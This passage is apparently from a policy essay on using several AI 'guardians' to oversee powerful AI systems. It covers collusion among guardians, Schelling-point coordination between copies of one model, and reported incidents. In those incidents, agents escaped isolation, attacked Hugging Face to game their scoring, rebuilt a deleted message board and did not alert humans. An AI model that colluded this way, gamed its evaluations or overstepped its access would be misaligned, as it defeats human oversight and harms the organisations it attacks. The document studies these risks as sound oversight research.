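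Foreign suppliers would be harder for one government to control. An article in Lawfare reports that Chinese models with published weights account for about 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. Adding one of these models to an American group of guardians would reduce the US government's control over the group, though it might give China's government some influence.

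Freezing a guardian deals with retraining more directly. Developers can compute a digital fingerprint of a model's weights and store it in several safe places. If a later fingerprint doesn't match the stored one, someone has changed the model. Computers can run this check continuously, which would remove the controller's chance to act between inspections. Publishing the weights goes further. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they are published. That is usually a danger, but it would help protect a guardian, because the developer couldn't recall every copy.

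A matching fingerprint proves only that the weights haven't changed. The guardian could have had a secret loyalty from the start, and someone could have changed its instructions, its permissions or the information it receives. A frozen guardian also falls behind the systems it supervises, so someone eventually has to approve a newer version. That decision is as important as appointing a judge, and a controller who can't alter the old guardian will probably try to influence the choice of its replacement.

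The remaining reply is to adopt rules that no single party can change. Davidson and his colleagues suggest dividing a model's development among separate teams, so that the people who write its rules don't also prepare its training data or train it. They also want contracts that give both the company and the government a veto over dangerous uses. AgentCity's constitution serves a similar purpose, but its panel can amend it.

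Lawmakers may also create new powers over every guardian at once. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes a US bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down their most advanced models after a catastrophic incident. There are good reasons to want such a power, and Anthropic itself says governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law. But the department could also use it to switch off guardians. Such a law would be safer if shutting down a guardian also stopped the systems it supervises, and if a court could quickly review the order.

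Davidson and his colleagues admit that "a powerful leader could remove many of these mitigations" on the way to seizing power. They still think the measures are worth having, because some can't be removed without another party's consent, and it is harder to find an excuse for abolishing those with few drawbacks. Leaders may also be opportunists who would never plan to seize power but would take it if it were easy. Fidesz fits that last argument fairly well, since a single election gave it the votes to rewrite the constitution. Law and Justice doesn't fit it, because it captured Poland's tribunal without such votes.

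## Whether a dominant AI system could subvert the others

Fidesz captured Hungary's Constitutional Court by using lawful powers to appoint judges and amend the constitution. An AI system has no such powers unless people grant them. A dominant system, meaning one much more capable or more widely relied on than the others, might be one of the guardians or the system they oversee. Either way, if people had let it do enough of the work of building and running the other systems, it could weaken them without any person intending it.

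### Powers that people might hand over

Four kinds of work would give a dominant system a hold over the other guardians:

- Writing their code or training data. Guardians that learn from the dominant system's examples may also learn its blind spots.
- Evaluating them. If its scores decide which guardians stay in service, those that often disagree with it may be the first to go.
- Choosing their successors. Fidesz gained a similar power when it took over the committee that nominated constitutional judges.
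- Supplying what they rely on. A guardian that reads the dominant system's summary of events instead of the original records can't object to anything the summary leaves out.

Handing this work to the most capable system would often look sensible, because that system would probably do it best. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes how a superintelligent system's narrow constitutional mandate could grow. Legislatures might lawfully give the system more subjects because it had performed well. It might exceed its mandate in a crisis, and people might approve afterwards because it had helped. The boundaries between subjects are also vague, so a system good at finding connections could always find a reason to cross them.

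Rost compares this with the dictators of ancient Rome, who received full authority in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, resigned after sixteen days. But he was only somewhat more powerful than the people around him, and they could have punished him for staying.

Any of this could do harm even if the dominant system did not seek power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, if the dominant system's summaries were bad, every guardian that depended on them would fail even though nobody had taken over.

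### Drexler and Yudkowsky on collusion

A dominant system would need fewer powers over the other guardians if they were willing to cooperate with it. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that designers can make such collusion fail even among superintelligent systems that nobody trusts. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which restates an argument from his earlier report, lists the conditions that affect whether collusion succeeds.

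| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | There are few | There are many |
| Refusals | Partial collusion is enough | One refusal ruins it |
| Similarity | They share histories and goals | Their histories differ and their goals conflict |
| Communication | Any two can exchange information | Information flows only through limited channels |
| Repetition | They meet often and see each other's actions | Each decides once and sees little |
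| Shared knowledge | They all know how they are placed | They don't |

Drexler thinks designers would want most of the right-hand column anyway. Competing proposals and hostile critics improve answers, and a fixed model with no memory of earlier cases gives more stable results.

Adding guardians makes collusion harder as long as the systems decide separately. Suppose each guardian gains 1 if all of them collude, and each participant loses 1 if anyone refuses and reports it. A guardian then expects to gain from joining only if it thinks the chance that all the others will join is above one half. It has to be more than 50 percent sure of the other guardian if there is only one, and about 93 percent sure of each if there are nine. The coordination problem that keeps courts from defending one another would then protect people from the guardians. But this protection depends on the voting rule.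 If six votes out of ten can approve an action, collusion can succeed despite four refusals, provided nobody investigates them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, answered Drexler in an online discussion. He imagined twenty systems, all much smarter than people, that would do better by cooperating than by betraying one another. He thinks it arrogant to assume that people could arrange for the systems to choose the worse outcome. He argues that each could predict how the others reason and cooperate with those likely to do the same. Their goals would not have to be similar, so long as they were not exact opposites. People couldn't join the bargain because they can't predict the systems' reasoning well enough. In the example, very capable systems could be almost certain that the others would cooperate, so a threshold of 93 percent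 would not stop them.

Drexler replied that he only has to show that some arrangements prevent collusion, and that dismissing a promising approach requires something close to a theorem. Another participant objected that systems with different long-term aims would be rivals for the same resources, so one might side with people against the rest. That is possible but risky to rely on, since the alliance would last only as long as people were useful to that system.

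Drexler and Yudkowsky differ mainly in the kind of system they assume. Drexler describes tools that perform bounded tasks, such as answering a question, and whose designers control what information reaches them. Yudkowsky describes agents with lasting aims, which would look for ways around any conditions their designers set. Both could be right about the systems they describe.

How easily AI guardians could collude depends largely on their job. A guardian that approves or blocks one payment at a time could fit Drexler's conditions well. A guardian that investigates a fraud lasting months needs a memory and some contact with other investigators, and both make collusion easier. Yudkowsky also worries about guardians in particular, because systems built to detect one another's deceptions have to become good at thinking about deception.

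### Copies of one model

Copies of one model are a separate case because they may not need to bargain. They tend to give the same answer to the same input, so ten copies are closer to one guardian than to ten. Each copy only has to expect the other nine to reason as it does, instead of being 93 percent sure of each one separately. Drexler accepts that designers must, for some purposes, treat several copies as a single source of information.

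*More than Independent* (2026) tested whether copies of an AI system could find one another without arranging it beforehand. Each copy took the same quiz with some of the answers in its private notes, and every player could edit a shared wiki. The instructions never mentioned that the other players were copies. Two copies could pass answers through the wiki only if they chose the same page title. They could do this because the same titles stood out to all of them, much as two strangers who had to meet in a city might both go to the main station at noon. A measurement taken between two copies predicted how often groups of up to sixteen colluded.

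Drexler's first condition, that larger numbers make collusion harder, holds only when success requires everyone to take part. If any two copies can benefit by finding each other, larger numbers make it easier. Suppose each copy chooses one title 60 percent of the time and two others 20 percent of the time each. Two copies then choose the same title 44 percent of the time, but in a group of sixteen, any one copy has about a 99 percent chance of sharing its title with at least one other.

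### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Experiments give some support to Drexler's emphasis on diversity. Keppo and co-authors (2025) found less collusion among language-model agents when there were more of them and their algorithms differed (cited in Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*).

It is less clear whether more capable models collude more. *PROVE* (2026) compares ten models, as released by their developers, in a test where agents could collude over many steps. Depending on the model, they colluded in 14 to 85 percent of episodes. Claude Opus 4.6, which was best at the assigned task, colluded in 82 percent. But in an exploratory comparison in *Colosseum* (2026), larger models tended to show less unprompted collusion in their actions than smaller ones.

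Models from one company can also differ greatly. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 at opposite ends of its scale in tests where only an agent's own report was visible. Nearly all the differences between models disappeared when the full record could be checked. This suggests that giving guardians the original records may matter as much as choosing the right model.

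METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the largest case outside an experiment. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated with one another during a cybersecurity test, although the company had meant to keep them isolated. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

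Many of the agents had tasks with no valid solution, and they cooperated mainly to find a way to pass anyway. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scoring system and 21 in helping their peers. Still, some agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the rest.

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, but almost all of them continued. None alerted a person, and the records of about 1,300 runs contain only three to six cases of an agent considering it. Some raised their concerns with the other agents instead, and occasionally this worked. One agent asked the group whether it could email an outside researcher, and another vetoed the plan. But the agents were a poor substitute for human oversight, because they were themselves breaking into a company's computers.

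Deleting the agents' shared message board did not end the problem. According to Scientific American, they re-created it by another method and resumed collaborating.

The case shows little about whether guardians from competing developers would collude. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. They had similar training and similar tasks, and one agent's success did not harm the others. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in certain situations. None of them had the job of watching the others. Guardians from competing developers could be trained differently and rewarded for catching one another. The incident is still a good reason not to count several guardians from one developer as independent.

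A slightly closer case comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran a cybersecurity test 122 times with seven models in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind. AISI does not report that models from different developers cooperated. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions it counted, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

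Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped that summer's incidents together although they involved different failures. The OpenAI case is the most relevant to plural guardians because of its scale and because the agents kept cooperating after the company tried to stop them.

### When one system is far more capable

Even guardians that never collude may fail if the dominant system far exceeds their abilities. Rost argues that checks which work independently between rough equals fail together once one party is far more capable. Between rough equals, the other checks still work when one is weak. If a central bank explains its reasoning badly, for example, legislators can still question its leaders, and the government can eventually replace them.

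All of these checks depend on overseers who can judge the bank's performance for themselves. Legislators can do this because inflation figures are public and they have their own economists. If an AI system were so capable that nobody could follow its reasoning, its overseers could not tell a good answer from a misleading one. Explanation and questioning would then fail as checks, and so would replacement, because the overseers would not know when to use it.

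The same problem can affect a group of guardians even if nobody has captured them, and the arithmetic is the same as for common control. Suppose that 30 percent of the dominant system's harmful actions are too complex for any guardian to recognize, and that each guardian independently misses 20 percent of the rest. Three guardians would then all miss about 31 percent of the harmful actions, and ten would still all miss about 30 percent. A weaker guardian may also defer to a stronger system.

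Rost's argument concerns only a single superintelligent authority over people and deliberately leaves aside arrangements in which several such systems check one another. Rost suggests that these checks could keep one system's failure from bringing down everything. Whether the argument applies to several guardians therefore depends on how much more capable the dominant system is than the next most capable one. If the gap is small, the guardians may be able to check one another even when people can't follow the details. People would then have the harder problem of knowing whether the guardians were doing so honestly.

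Rost also calls a gap "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough to sustain these checks, so it is partly true by definition that the checks fail at that point. The more useful claim is that checks that look separate can depend on the same thing without anyone noticing until that thing is gone.

Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku or a mathematical proof, so a weaker guardian can safely check some of a stronger system's work. Policy proposals are harder to check because their effects may take years to appear. If the only difficulty is that nobody can yet see how a system reasons, better tools may solve it. Rost accepts that this would change the conclusion considerably, because the worst version of the problem arises only if people can't follow the reasoning even with full access to it.

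Chin and colleagues make the related point that a human overseer of a process too complex to understand may be unable to decide, and so do nothing. The supervision then fails in a way its designers could have predicted. This is a reason to give a weak guardian a narrow question it can answer, such as whether a payment went to an approved account, instead of asking it to judge a whole plan.

### Which human remedies carry over

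Governments and companies have long experience preventing collusion among people. Idowu and colleagues sort their methods into sanctions, rewards for confessing, monitoring, market design and governance, and propose an AI version of each.

Separating overseers from operators is the idea that carries over best to plural guardians. Idowu and colleagues recommend that the team that improves agents' performance should not decide what counts as suspicious or when to impose penalties. Similarly, the dominant system should not train, evaluate, replace or brief the systems that check it. The drawback is that weaker systems or slower people would have to do this work. A sensible compromise might let the dominant system draft some of the guardians' code for others to inspect, while people still choose the guardians' successors and the guardians receive the original records.

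Rotation carries over less well to AI guardians. Regulators rotate staff to keep them from adopting the views of the firms they oversee. Rotation is easy with software, and a different guardian could review each case. But replacing one copy of a model with another changes almost nothing, and even models from different developers can make the same mistakes. Someone also has to choose the pool of guardians. Drawing them at random from a varied pool of models that several parties had approved would make the outcome harder to rig.

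Outside audits are promising, but METR's investigation shows a practical problem. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. METR found that these agents often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. It noticed no specific lies but could not rule them out. Using another developer's model would have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read confidential records.

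The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants auditors to investigate whether particular training runs caused the misbehavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, which is too slow to stop a system that can act in hours. Idowu and colleagues recommend making some audits random to discourage misconduct.

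Rewards for confessing are more doubtful. In the European truck cartel, the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing the scheme. The reward worked because MAN cared about money and would still exist when the authorities imposed the fines. Developers can easily reset, copy or slightly alter an AI agent, so it is hard to say which agent should receive the reward or the punishment. Agents might also learn to file false reports about their competitors.

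Giving guardians a simple way to report problems would still be worthwhile. Some of the few OpenAI agents that considered alerting people saw no easy way to do so. Idowu and colleagues warn that limits on communication, which Drexler recommends, could also make reporting harder. A channel that lets each guardian message people but not other guardians would avoid most of that conflict.

Training can also reduce an AI model's tendency to collude, a remedy that no competition authority has, whereas a fine only makes collusion less attractive. *PROVE* took a model from the middle of its comparison and cut its collusion rate to 1 percent with fewer than 200 training interactions, without making it worse at its task. The model was tested in the same environment it trained in, so it may behave differently elsewhere. Idowu and colleagues also warn that agents may learn to avoid the patterns that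 bring penalties while continuing to collude in other ways. Someone must also hold the power to retrain the guardians, and a controller could use that power to capture them.
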